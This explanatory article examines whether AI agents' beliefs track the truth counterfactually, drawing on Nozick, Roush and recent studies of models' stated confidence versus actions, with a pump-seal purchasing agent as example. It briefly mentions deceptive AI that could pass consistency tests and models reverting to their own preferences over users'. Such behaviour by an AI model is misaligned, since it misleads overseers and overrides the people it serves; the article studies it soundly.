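# Whether AI agents' beliefs can be made to track the truth counterfactually

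## What does it mean for a belief to track the truth counterfactually?

A belief tracks the truth counterfactually if its holder would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. The idea comes from epistemology. The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge around it in 1981, and philosophers have debated it ever since. It matters for artificial intelligence because software agents now book travel, buy goods, write code and send messages based on what they believe. If the facts change and an agent's beliefs don't, its next action may be wrong even though the agent has not malfunctioned.

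A language-model agent is a language model together with the prompts, tools, stored notes and software through which it acts. The model produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a search or placing an order, then feeds the results back to the model. The agent's information can be in three places. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, store what the model learned from its training text and normally stay fixed while the agent works. The current input contains everything the model processes at a given step: instructions, the conversation so far, tool outputs, and any documents the software has fetched from outside (called retrieval). A memory store, separate from the weights, holds notes that the software reloads in later sessions.

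Suppose an agent that buys spare parts for a factory has to determine whether a certain pump seal is in stock before ordering it. Its weights may favour "yes", because the supplier's catalogue was in the training text. Its memory store may contain a note from last Tuesday recording 40 units. Its current input may contain the supplier's inventory page as it stood a minute ago. If the agent then orders the seal, it has an action-relevant belief that the part is in stock, meaning a state that represents something as being so and affects what the agent does. (Whether a language model has beliefs in a richer sense is a further question.) If another customer had bought the last box this morning, the inventory page would be different, but Tuesday's note and the weights would be the same.

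### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick wanted to know what a true belief lacks when it is true only by luck. A standard example, which Zhao uses in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure*, is a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Someone glances at it and correctly concludes that it is 12:00. The person had a decent reason for the belief, but glancing a minute earlier or later would have produced the same belief, and it would have been false.

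In an abridged reprint of the 1981 text, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gave four conditions under which a person S knows a proposition p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not hold this belief.
4. If p were true, S would hold it.

Philosophers now call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. But Nozick used "sensitivity" for the two conditions together and called condition 3 "variation", as Becker and Black point out in *The resilience of sensitivity*.

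The usual way to evaluate "if p were not true" is to imagine possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, and order them by how closely they resemble the actual one. Condition 3 holds if S does not believe p in the closest worlds where p is false, whatever S believes in more distant ones. For the pump seal, the closest worlds where it is out of stock are ordinary ones in which a large order came in or a delivery ran late. An agent that reads the live inventory page would notice, but an agent that relies on Tuesday's note would not. If an intruder had rigged the supplier's database to show 40 units when the shelf was empty, the agent reading the live page would be wrong too. That possibility counts against the agent's belief only if it might really have happened had the shelf been empty.

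Condition 4 requires that the person would still believe p in slightly different circumstances where p is true. It is not redundant, because conditions 1 and 2 require only that p is true and believed in the actual circumstances. Nozick's example is a person floating in a tank, whose operators stimulate the person's brain to produce the belief "I am floating in a tank". The belief is sensitive, because outside the tank there would be no stimulation and no belief. But the operators could just as easily have produced some other belief, so the person might well have been in the tank without believing it. In a case Nozick borrows from Gilbert Harman, a dictator dies, the newspapers report it, and then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but would have given it up like everyone else after opening a later edition. A purchasing agent is in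 the same position if it read a correct stock page and happened not to receive the supplier's mistaken "discontinued" email.

The conditions need one repair. Suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her the upset, and she would have believed them. Condition 3 therefore fails, even though she can see that he is well. Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the method by which she forms the belief. As Barrington restates it in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, condition 3 becomes: if p were not true and S were to use method M to arrive at a belief about whether p, then S would not believe, via M, that p. The grandmother's method is looking at the boy, so what she would have believed by trusting her family doesn't count. Much of the later dispute concerns this repair.

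### Why an accurate agent can be insensitive

Suppose the seal is in stock 99% of the time, and an agent always believes that it is, without checking anything. The agent is right 99% of the time, but its belief is insensitive, because it still believes the seal is in stock whenever the shelf is empty. Lotteries have the same structure. *Tracking the Evidence* describes someone who believes, of each of many tickets in a fair lottery, that the ticket will lose. Almost all of these beliefs are true, but none is sensitive, since the person would believe the same of the winning ticket.

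Probability makes the difference between accuracy and sensitivity easy to measure. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaced Nozick's two "if" conditions with conditional probabilities. Write b for "S believes that p". Then S tracks p if

- P(not-b | not-p) > s, which is sensitivity, and
- P(b | p) > t, which is adherence.

In other words, belief is likely when p is true and unlikely when p is false. The thresholds s and t are below 1. Roush sets s according to how bad a false belief would be for whoever is judging the case, and t according to how bad a missed truth would be. Both were 0.95 in Roush's 2005 book, according to *Tracking Truth*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

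A little arithmetic shows why the costs belong in the definition. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two probabilities:

accuracy = P(p) × P(b | p) + P(not-p) × P(not-b | not-p)

When p is true 99% of the time, accuracy depends almost entirely on adherence and very little on sensitivity. Over 10,000 checks, an agent that always believes p places 100 orders for a part that is not there. An agent with adherence and sensitivity both at 0.95 places only 5 such orders, but it also holds back 495 orders that it should have placed. Its accuracy is 95%, compared with 99% for the first agent, but it is still the better agent if a bad order costs more than about 5.2 times as much as a needless delay (495 divided by 95). A bad order may well cost that much when the part is a pump seal and a plant is standing idle, but not when the order is for paper clips.

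Roush also prefers probability because similarity seems the wrong measure of which possibilities matter. Suppose someone is looking at a tree. In one possible world, a freakish cosmic ray has vaporised the tree and hovers in its place, looking exactly like it. In another, landscapers have dug the tree up and driven it away. The world with the ray is more similar to the actual one, but it seems irrelevant to whether the viewer knows that a tree is there, because it is so improbable. Roush's version weights every scenario by its probability, so nobody has to decide which ones count as "close". It is also more convenient for engineers, who can estimate a probability from repeated trials.

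"Sensitivity" means something different in medicine and machine learning, where it is a test's rate of true positives, such as the share of people with a disease whom the test flags. That corresponds to P(b | p), which is adherence, so the agent that always believes the part is in stock has a medical sensitivity of 100%. The medical counterpart of philosophical sensitivity is specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears.

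### Safety, the rival condition

Many philosophers who like the general idea prefer a condition called safety. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have held it and been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes three main versions. Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any similar case, and accepts that one cannot say which cases are similar without relying on judgments about knowledge. Duncan Pritchard allows no false beliefs in the closest possible worlds, but allows a few in worlds slightly further out. Ernest Sosa states safety as a conditional: if someone were to believe p, p would be true.

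Sosa's formula looks like the contrapositive of Nozick's condition 3, but the two are not equivalent, because a counterfactual conditional does not entail its contrapositive. In David Lewis's example, if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he might have been glad to go without her. Sensitivity concerns whether S has the belief in situations where p is false, while safety concerns whether p is true in situations where S has the belief. A rough probabilistic counterpart of safety is therefore P(p | b), the share of the agent's "in stock" beliefs that are true, which is 99% for the agent that always believes "in stock".

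Suppose the supplier makes the seals on site and keeps a year's supply, so that no ordinary event could empty the shelf. The always-believing agent's belief is now safe, since it could not easily have been wrong, but it is no more responsive to the shelf than before. In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey makes the general point that if p is true in all nearby worlds and S believes p in all of them, the belief is safe whether or not it responds to the fact. This is a weakness for an agent that will run for months, because if the supplier closes the workshop and starts keeping a week's supply, the belief stops being safe and the agent does not detect the change.

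Still, safety does not count errors in far-fetched situations against a believer. John Greco, whose argument Becker and Black summarise, thinks this is right because we call people knowledgeable to pick out good informants, who need only be reliable in situations like the present one. But safety has its own counterexamples. In *Is Knowledge Safe?*, Baumann (2008) imagines two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, who each work in a perfect mask of the other. Gottit's mask slips, for the only time ever, and a witness recognises him. Baumann takes it as plain that the witness knows the robber is Gottit, yet the witness could easily have formed the same belief falsely by seeing Nogood in his Gottit mask.

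### Objections and replies

The most famous objection to sensitivity is that it violates closure, the principle that someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, should be able to know q by inferring it from p. Nozick accepted this consequence. When he was writing in Jerusalem, he knew that he was there. His being in Jerusalem implies that he was not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri, with operators stimulating him to believe that he was in Jerusalem. But if he had been in that tank, he would still have believed that he was not. So on his theory, he knew that he was in Jerusalem but did not know that he was not in the tank. The purchasing agent faces the same problem. It may track whether the seal is in stock. If the seal is in stock, then the page is not showing 40 units while the shelf is empty. But if the page were showing 40 units while the shelf was empty, the agent would still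 believe that this was not happening.

Many philosophers find this consequence unacceptable, and a variant of it looks even worse. *Philosophical Explanations* notes that, on this theory, one can know "p and q" without knowing q. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that the seal is in stock and costs $12. It reads the price live but takes the availability from an old note. Prices change daily and the shelf is rarely empty, so if the combined claim were false, the price would most likely be the reason. The agent would then notice and give up the combined claim. It therefore tracks "in stock at $12" but not "in stock", because it would go on trusting the note if the shelf were empty.

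Nozick replied by rejecting closure. Logical implication preserves truth, so a condition that passes along implications will probably concern only what happens when p and q are true. Such a condition cannot make a belief vary with the fact, as Nozick wanted. Others have tried to keep both closure and sensitivity. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies sensitivity to a person's reasons. A boy at the zoo knows that an animal is a zebra from the way it looks, and infers that it is not a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey. His reason for the conclusion is the fact that the animal is a zebra, which would not be a fact if it were a zonkey. So he knows that it isn't one, although he could not tell the two apart by sight. Zhao's paper on closure argues that the problem does not favour safety over sensitivity, because once one specifies the methods of belief formation, either both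 conditions preserve closure or both lose it.

Roush's treatment is the most useful for anyone building a system, because it quantifies how much sensitivity can be lost through inference. In an earlier version of the theory, knowledge could pass along any number of known implications. Since each inference adds a little potential error, a belief at the end of a long enough chain would count as knowledge even if it was no better than a coin toss. The 2012 paper calculates how this error grows. Let s be the sensitivity of the belief in the premise q, and let z be the probability that the believer does not believe the conclusion given that they do not believe q. A higher z means that the conclusion rests more firmly on the belief in q. After m steps of inference, the sensitivity of the conclusion is at least s × z^m. With both values at 0.95, that is 0.90 after one step, 0.86 after two and 0.81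 after three. A single inference from two premises gives 0.86, because either premise may be wrong. Roush therefore proposed that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is within a fixed number of steps from something the believer tracks, with one step as the basic case. Roush eventually argued that the theory can have the benefits of closure without a special clause for it, because a belief one step from a premise with sensitivity above s/z already has sensitivity above s and so meets the standard.

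The next objection is that sensitivity rules out ordinary inductive knowledge, which is knowledge of unobserved cases based on observed ones. Jonathan Vogel and Sosa pressed this objection, and Sosa's garbage chute became the standard example. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. The chute has never failed, so surely he knows this. But if the bag had not reached the basement, presumably because it had snagged on the way, he would still have believed it was there. An AI purchasing agent is in the same position if it sees a reliable courier collect a parcel and, two days later, believes without a delivery scan that the parcel has arrived.

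Some defenders of sensitivity accept the result. Kelly Becker and Roush hold that Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely in the basement. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, finds this implausible because people ordinarily take themselves to know that the sun will rise, not just that it probably will. Other defenders, including Troy Cross and Kevin Wallbridge, deny that Ernie's belief is insensitive. If the chute is as reliable as described, a snagged bag is a remote possibility. If the bag were not in the basement, it would more likely be because Ernie had been busy and never dropped it, or because the chute had been closed for maintenance. In either case, he would not have believed the bag was there.

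Whether that reply works depends on how one holds the method fixed, and Zhao finds a problem with both ways of doing so. One can put the method in the "if" part: in the closest world where p is false *and S uses M*, does S believe p? Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down the chute, which excludes the worlds where he never dropped it. In the closest remaining world the bag snags and he still believes p, so his belief is insensitive. Or one can put the method in the "then" part: in the closest world where p is false, does S believe p *via M*? Ernie's belief passes this test, but so do some beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is too poor to tell a sick boy from a healthy one. Had her grandson been ill, she would have relied on what the family told her, not on her eyes. She would not have formed the false belief by looking, so her belief passes, although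 looking at him gave her almost no evidence of his health. Zhao concludes that no single placement gets all the cases right.

Barrington adds that there is no principled way to say how narrowly to describe a method. If the method is "looking at the grandson", one can invent a case in which the sick boy would have sat quietly with a book and the grandmother would have thought him merely absorbed. If it is "watching the grandson zip around", the boy zips around in every situation under consideration, sick or not, so no belief formed that way could be sensitive. The same problem arises in testing an agent, since "reads the inventory page" is a method that can give different answers, while "reads '40 units' on the inventory page" can give only one.

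### A requirement for engineers

These objections seriously weaken sensitivity as a definition of knowledge, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance. But someone who wants a purchasing agent not to order missing parts does not need a definition of knowledge. Topey argues that defining knowledge was never the main reason to be interested in sensitivity. In Topey's view, sensitivity matters as an imperfect stand-in for responsiveness, the connection between the world being a certain way and the belief being what it is, which keeps a true belief from being a coincidence. An engineer can ask for that connection directly, and only in some beliefs.

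On this view, most of the counterexamples become design decisions. Ernie's belief about the rubbish is insensitive, but that is tolerable because chutes rarely jam and a stray bag does little harm. If an agent's belief about a parcel is insensitive in the same way, and the parcel contains a part that a hospital needs tonight, the agent has a good reason to wait for the delivery scan. Because closure fails, an agent that tracks stock levels does not thereby track whether the inventory page is genuine, so someone must secure the page separately. The trouble with conjunctions is a reason to test beliefs about price and availability one at a time.

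The dispute over methods also matters somewhat less here, because the designer can choose what to hold fixed and can test the agent under more than one choice. Suppose the supplier takes the page down whenever the seal runs out, and the agent then falls back on Tuesday's note. Judged by the method of reading the live page, the agent's belief is sensitive, just as the grandmother's is, but the agent as a whole would still order a seal that is out of stock. Philosophers deciding whether the grandmother knows have reason to disregard what she would have believed by other means, but a factory owner has no such reason and should want both the live reading and the whole agent to pass the sensitivity test.

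Sensitivity is a useful test for beliefs about stock levels, prices and appointments, but not for beliefs in necessary truths such as theorems of arithmetic, because there is no possible situation in which those are false. A belief can also track the truth without anyone having reason to think so. Barrington describes a patient who chooses a medical test that a mass of evidence has discredited. By an extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the test is excellent. Barrington denies that the patient gains knowledge by trusting the result. An agent's designer might be content with such a test if it worked, but would have no grounds for deploying it.

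### Sensitivity to facts and sensitivity to evidence

An agent has no direct contact with the warehouse, so its beliefs depend on the text and data it receives. Nozick's conditions do not separate the connection between the fact and this evidence from the connection between the evidence and the belief. Nozick noticed that Fred Dretske, who had proposed a similar theory a decade earlier, did separate them, connecting the evidence to the fact and the belief to the fact through the evidence. On Dretske's view, a reason is good enough for knowledge only if it would have been absent had the belief been false. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* quotes Dretske as writing that one can learn things from other people, but "only from people who wouldn't say it unless it were true".

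An agent's belief is *evidence sensitive* if it changes when the text or data given to the agent changes, and *fact sensitive* if it changes when the world changes. Suppose an agent reads a copy of a supplier's inventory page that the supplier refreshes once a night, and its beliefs about stock update immediately whenever the page is edited. Those beliefs are evidence sensitive, but for most of the day they are not fact sensitive, because changes in stock don't appear on the page until the next refresh.

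Let e stand for "the page shows the part in stock", and suppose the agent's belief depends on the shelf only through the page. Then

P(not-b | not-p) = P(not-e | not-p) × P(not-b | not-e) + P(e | not-p) × P(not-b | e)

If the page is correct 95% of the time when the shelf is empty, and the agent follows the page 95% of the time whatever it shows, the agent's fact sensitivity is about 0.905. If the page is correct for only half of the empty shelves, an agent that follows it perfectly has a fact sensitivity of 0.5, and reading the page better won't raise that figure. Each additional link between the shelf and the page can lower fact sensitivity further.

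More sensitivity to evidence is not always better. The readers in Harman's story who believed the false denials were responding to the evidence in front of them, and they lost a true belief as a result. An agent that revises its view with every message it receives will follow a forged stock notice as readily as a genuine one. It needs to respond only to evidence that varies with the facts.

Evidence sensitivity is easier to test than fact sensitivity. A developer can change "40 units" to "0 units" in the agent's input and see within seconds whether it still places the order. To test fact sensitivity, someone has to empty the shelf, wait until it empties, or build a simulated supplier whose pages go stale the way the real ones do.

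## Which states of an AI agent count as beliefs it acts on?

Testing whether an agent's beliefs follow the facts requires knowing what it believes, and asking it may not be enough. Suppose the purchasing agent says there is a 90% chance that the pump seal is in stock, then doesn't order it. The number may have had nothing to do with the decision, or the agent may have had some other reason not to order. In the first case, an engineer could make the number track the actual stock without preventing any bad orders.

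### Do language models have beliefs?

Some researchers doubt that language models believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans track the truth on many subjects. A model might likewise represent what is true because doing so helps it predict text.

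Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model trained only to predict text arguably has no beliefs. Its internal states may carry information about the world, but so do animal tracks in the snow, and snow has no beliefs. Representing the world is not enough for belief either, because beliefs must also be held to a standard of truth. Someone who falsely believes she is the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not. The internal states of a text-prediction model are judged by how well they help it predict, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be a mistake if it led to better predictions. Such a model can acquire beliefs if developers train it further and reward truthful answers. Most models that people use have had some further training of this kind, so the argument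 has less force against today's agents.

Interpretationists set aside these questions about inner states and attribute beliefs based on behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. For example, an agent believes the seal is in stock if one can predict its orders well enough by supposing that it is rational, believes this and wants the pump running.

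Herrmann and Levinstein ask for an internal representation of truth, which the model uses to mark a claim as true or false. They give four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model should have true beliefs, the representation mostly marks true claims as true.
- **Coherence.** The representation respects logic and survives rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.
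- **Uniformity.** The same representation works across subjects, for example for the locations of cities as well as the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model draws on the representation when producing its output. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that is evidence of use.

They chose to look inside the model partly because its behaviour gave them so little evidence of its beliefs. In 2024 they could describe language models as systems that only output text, have no clear preferences and cannot collect on a bet. An agent that places orders and sends messages provides more evidence, although its preferences may still be unclear. Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations has its own difficulties.

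These views also differ in how much else a system must believe to hold one belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) separates a weak sense of belief from a strong one. In the weak sense, a model believes a proposition if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. In the strong sense, it must also believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. Its example is whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. The weak sense is better for finding out why an agent acted. An agent may believe that the seal is out of stock and cancel the order, but fail to infer that Friday's repair cannot go ahead. It is more useful to say that the agent has the belief and missed a consequence than that it has no belief.

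### Acting as if something were true

Francis Ward and colleagues needed a definition of belief that they could apply to AI systems without making claims about their minds, because they wanted to define deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate their solution, which replaces belief as a mental state with a behavioural notion called acceptance. An agent believes p if

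1. it acts as though it observes that p is true, and
2. it would act differently if it observed that p is false.

If the agent would do the same thing either way, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it believes p.

Editing the purchasing agent's input, as in a test of evidence sensitivity, can show which is the case. If the agent doesn't order when everything it reads shows "0 units", it had been acting on a belief that the seal was in stock. If it orders anyway, it may just be following an instruction to order a seal every Monday. The agent in the previous section that always believes the part is in stock could be either kind. If it never checks but would cancel the order if it saw an out-of-stock notice, it has an insensitive belief. If no notice would stop it, it has no identifiable belief about stock, and improving its information won't help.

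Ward's second condition requires a form of sensitivity to evidence, not to facts. An agent that relies on Tuesday's note can therefore accept, in Ward's sense, that the seal is in stock without being sensitive to whether it actually is.

"Acceptance" has an older meaning in philosophy. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) explains that, for L. Jonathan Cohen, accepting p means adopting a policy of treating p as a premise, without judging it to be true. Scientists accept Newtonian mechanics in this sense when they use it as an approximation. If an operator tells the purchasing agent to assume that everything in the catalogue is available, the agent may order the seal on that premise even though it estimates only a 60% chance that the seal is in stock. If the seal is out of stock, the factory gets the same bad order as it would from a false belief,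 but the remedy is to change the instruction.

### Comparing what an agent says with what it does

If an agent can state a probability, researchers can compare it with the agent's actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing what the agent wants. The researchers give a model a case, such as a patient's age and heart-scan findings, and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate context that doesn't include this answer, they present the same case and ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separating the contexts prevents the model from choosing an action to match its stated probability. The researchers know whether each patient had the condition, but don't tell the model.

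They then apply a sufficiency test. If the stated probability sums up everything the agent has worked out about the outcome, then its action should give no further information once that probability is known:

P(outcome | stated probability, action) = P(outcome | stated probability)

Suppose the purchasing agent states a 70% chance that the seal is in stock on 200 occasions, and the records show the following:

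| Agent's choice | Occasions | Seal in stock | Share in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Hold back | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Both together | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The stated probability is calibrated, since the seal was in stock on exactly 70% of these occasions. But the agent ordered far more often when the seal was in stock. Some detail in its input, perhaps a line about delivery times, must have affected its choices without affecting the probability it stated. Yamin and colleagues write that agents like this "know more than they say". An observer who predicts 70% every time has a mean squared error of 0.21. An observer who also sees the action can predict 90% after an order and 40% otherwise, which reduces the error by 29%, to 0.15.

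Passing the sufficiency test is not enough, because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass it too. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether the agent's choices shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. Let q_a(p) be the probability that the agent takes action a when it states p, and let d_a be how much more valuable that action is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Then for any two stated probabilities p < p′,

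Σ q_a(p) × d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) × d_a

The researchers don't know the values d_a, so they look for any set of values that makes the inequality hold throughout. The purchasing agent passes if it orders 10% of the time when it states a low probability, 45% when it states a medium one and 85% when it states a high one. It fails if the figures are 10%, 60% and 40%. It would also pass if its ordering rate fell steadily as the stated probability rose, because the researchers assume nothing about the agent's aims, and a saboteur might prefer to order parts that are missing.

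Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four diagnostic tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix this. The failure was largest for Llama, where knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average, compared with about 5 or 6% for the others. The monotonicity results were better, with a clear upward shift in nine combinations and a clear violation in only one, Llama on childhood fever.

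A plain "yes" looks the same whether an agent is 55% or 95% confident, but the agent's actions can reveal the difference. In a pilot with a fictional currency, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that models were right about 99% of the time when they staked 40,000 coins or more, and much less often when they staked little.

If an agent passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, then in the cases tested it behaves as a roughly rational agent who held the stated belief could. They compare passing to failing to falsify the agent's report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

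### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer measures imperfectly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolves in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, three to elicit in different ways how likely something was and 13 to elicit a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts expressed four rules in three forms each. For example, they might tell a model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least a third, tell it to assume that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer it a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise. Someone who wants the best average result would make the same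 decision in all three forms.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case has a single degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision under prompt j, they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

where β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. After fitting the formula on some cases, they took new ones, estimated z from the probability reports alone and predicted the decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, meaning that the predictions put that share of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding a second hidden quantity did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined, but weaker models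 did much worse.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had found far less agreement. They measured seven models' confidence in future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's probabilities and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely when the market probability is 40% should bet on the event. No model bet in the direction its confidence implied more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet the opposite way in most cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin toss, so a simple inability to bet doesn't explain the result.

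Pal and colleagues also challenged the models by telling them their answers were wrong. A consistent model should more readily give up answers it is less confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1 for this consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was more likely to give up answers it was more confident in.

The two papers differ partly because they tested different models. Pal and colleagues tested none newer than Gemini 2.5, while Smolin and Wilder included GPT-5.6 Terra and found that coherence rose with capability. But the papers also use different standards. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence and declines a bet that pays two to one, which is worth taking at anything above 33%. Pal and colleagues compare a model's bet with the best bet for its stated confidence, so they would count this as inconsistent. But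 if the model reliably takes such bets above 70% and declines them below, a single belief still predicts all its choices, and Smolin and Wilder would count it as coherent but cautious. They found that weaker models often required a higher probability when a decision took the form of a bet, while the strongest model rarely did. Caution can explain a small bet or none at all, but not a bet on the opposite side, so some of the inconsistency that Pal and colleagues found must be real.

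Pal and colleagues offer two explanations. Their methods may not measure the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that both explanations apply to weaker models, because these models' stated probabilities are poor measures of their hidden beliefs and those beliefs are poor predictors of their behaviour. For the strongest models, a stated probability is a good measure of the belief they act on, at least in one-off decisions of this kind.

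A good measure of belief still doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty and then answered anyway, even under heavy penalties for mistakes. Preferences may be the problem in some cases. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes further work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. The purchasing agent that reports 90% and doesn't order may believe what it reports but give more weight to avoiding a mistaken order than the factory owner does.

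### What holds the belief?

An AI agent's belief could belong to the model's weights, to one running instance of the model (the weights plus the text in its current input), or to the whole agent, including its memory store and software. These three can have different beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can change its view within a conversation while its weights stay the same. An instance that has read "0 units" can believe that the seal is out of stock, while a new instance with the same weights starts from what the model learned in training.

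Instances of a model can differ even when they receive the same input, because the model's reasoning varies from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. One instance's responses usually helped to predict another's, but responses from the same instance generally gave better predictions. So if an auditor wants to know why an agent ordered a missing part, restarting the model and asking whether the part is in stock may reveal a different belief from the one behind the order. It is better to ask a copy that continues from the same input and reasoning.

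Whether an agent acts on a belief also depends on the software around the model. Suppose the model writes that the seal is in stock, but the ordering software checks the supplier's database and blocks the order. The instance has a false belief, but the agent as a whole does not act on it. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between parts of a system, in an experiment that gave a scripted falsehood to agents with different levels of trust in its source. Agents that trusted the source acted on the falsehood all week, performing roughly nine hundred futile actions per run because of it, even though the system's shared record of what had happened in its world was correct and never included it. Agents that distrusted the source performed no such actions.

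An accurate record doesn't help if the agent doesn't act on it. A test of a purchasing agent should target the belief that determines whether it places an order, so the test should include the notes, pages and checks that are in place when it orders. A note in the memory store is part of that belief only if the software loads it and it affects the order.

### Coherent beliefs can be false

Suppose someone accidentally shuffles the purchasing agent's stock notes, so that each part has another part's count. The agent's beliefs about individual parts then have nothing to do with what is on the shelves. But it still states a high probability when the note shows plenty of units, and orders accordingly. It passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its actions carry no information beyond its stated probabilities and it orders more often as those probabilities rise. Its bets, decisions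 and reports could all fit a single hidden belief. It also accepts what the notes record in Ward's sense, because it would hold back if it read "0 units".

Real models' stated beliefs can also match their actions much better than they match the truth. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), five models explored biochemical "fitness landscapes", which map each possible variant to how well it performs. Across 13,484 reasoning traces, the models' stated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the beliefs researchers inferred from their actions. But the stated beliefs separated better variants from worse ones only modestly well across the whole landscape, scoring a little above 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers expected this, since each model had seen only a small part of the landscape.

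## Where can the connection between a fact and an action break?

The agent with the shuffled stock notes reasons well from bad records. Shuffling the notes disconnects its beliefs from what is on the shelves, but the connection can also break at several other points, in a different way at each. Information about the shelf usually passes through a database record, a search index, a retrieved passage and a summary before the purchasing agent forms a belief and orders a pump seal.

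| Link | A typical failure |
|---|---|
| Shelf to database record | A customer takes the last box, and a clerk enters the sale hours later |
| Record to search index | The index still holds last night's copy of the record |
| Index to retrieved passage | The search misses the record and returns nothing, or a page about a similar seal |
| Passage to summary | The summary keeps "40 units" and drops "as of Tuesday, unconfirmed" |
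| Summary to belief | The agent reads a missing figure as zero, or relies on its weights instead |
| Belief to action | The agent follows a standing instruction, or another customer buys the last box before the order goes through |

### How errors build up along the chain

Suppose that each stage can only indicate "yes, in stock" or "no". Youden's index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, measures how well a link passes on the difference:

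J = P(output "yes" | input "yes") − P(output "yes" | input "no")

A perfect link has an index of 1, and a link whose output doesn't depend on its input has an index of 0. For the whole path from shelf to belief, J is P(b | p) − P(b | not-p), which equals adherence plus sensitivity minus 1. The agent that always believes the seal is in stock therefore scores 0, even if it is right 99% of the time.

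If each stage depends only on the one before it, the indices multiply. Let J₁ be the index of the link from shelf to record, and J₂ that of the link from record to search index. Emptying the shelf lowers the chance that the record shows "yes" by J₁. The chance that the search index shows "yes" then falls by J₂ times that drop, or J₁ × J₂. Each later link multiplies the drop by its own index.

Five links lead from the shelf to the belief. If each link has a 5% error rate in both directions, its index is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the index of the whole path is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Because the errors are symmetrical, the agent believes "in stock" about 80% of the time when the seal is on the shelf and about 20% of the time when the shelf is empty. If a sixth link, from belief to action, had the same error rate, the agent would place an order for about 23% of empty shelves.

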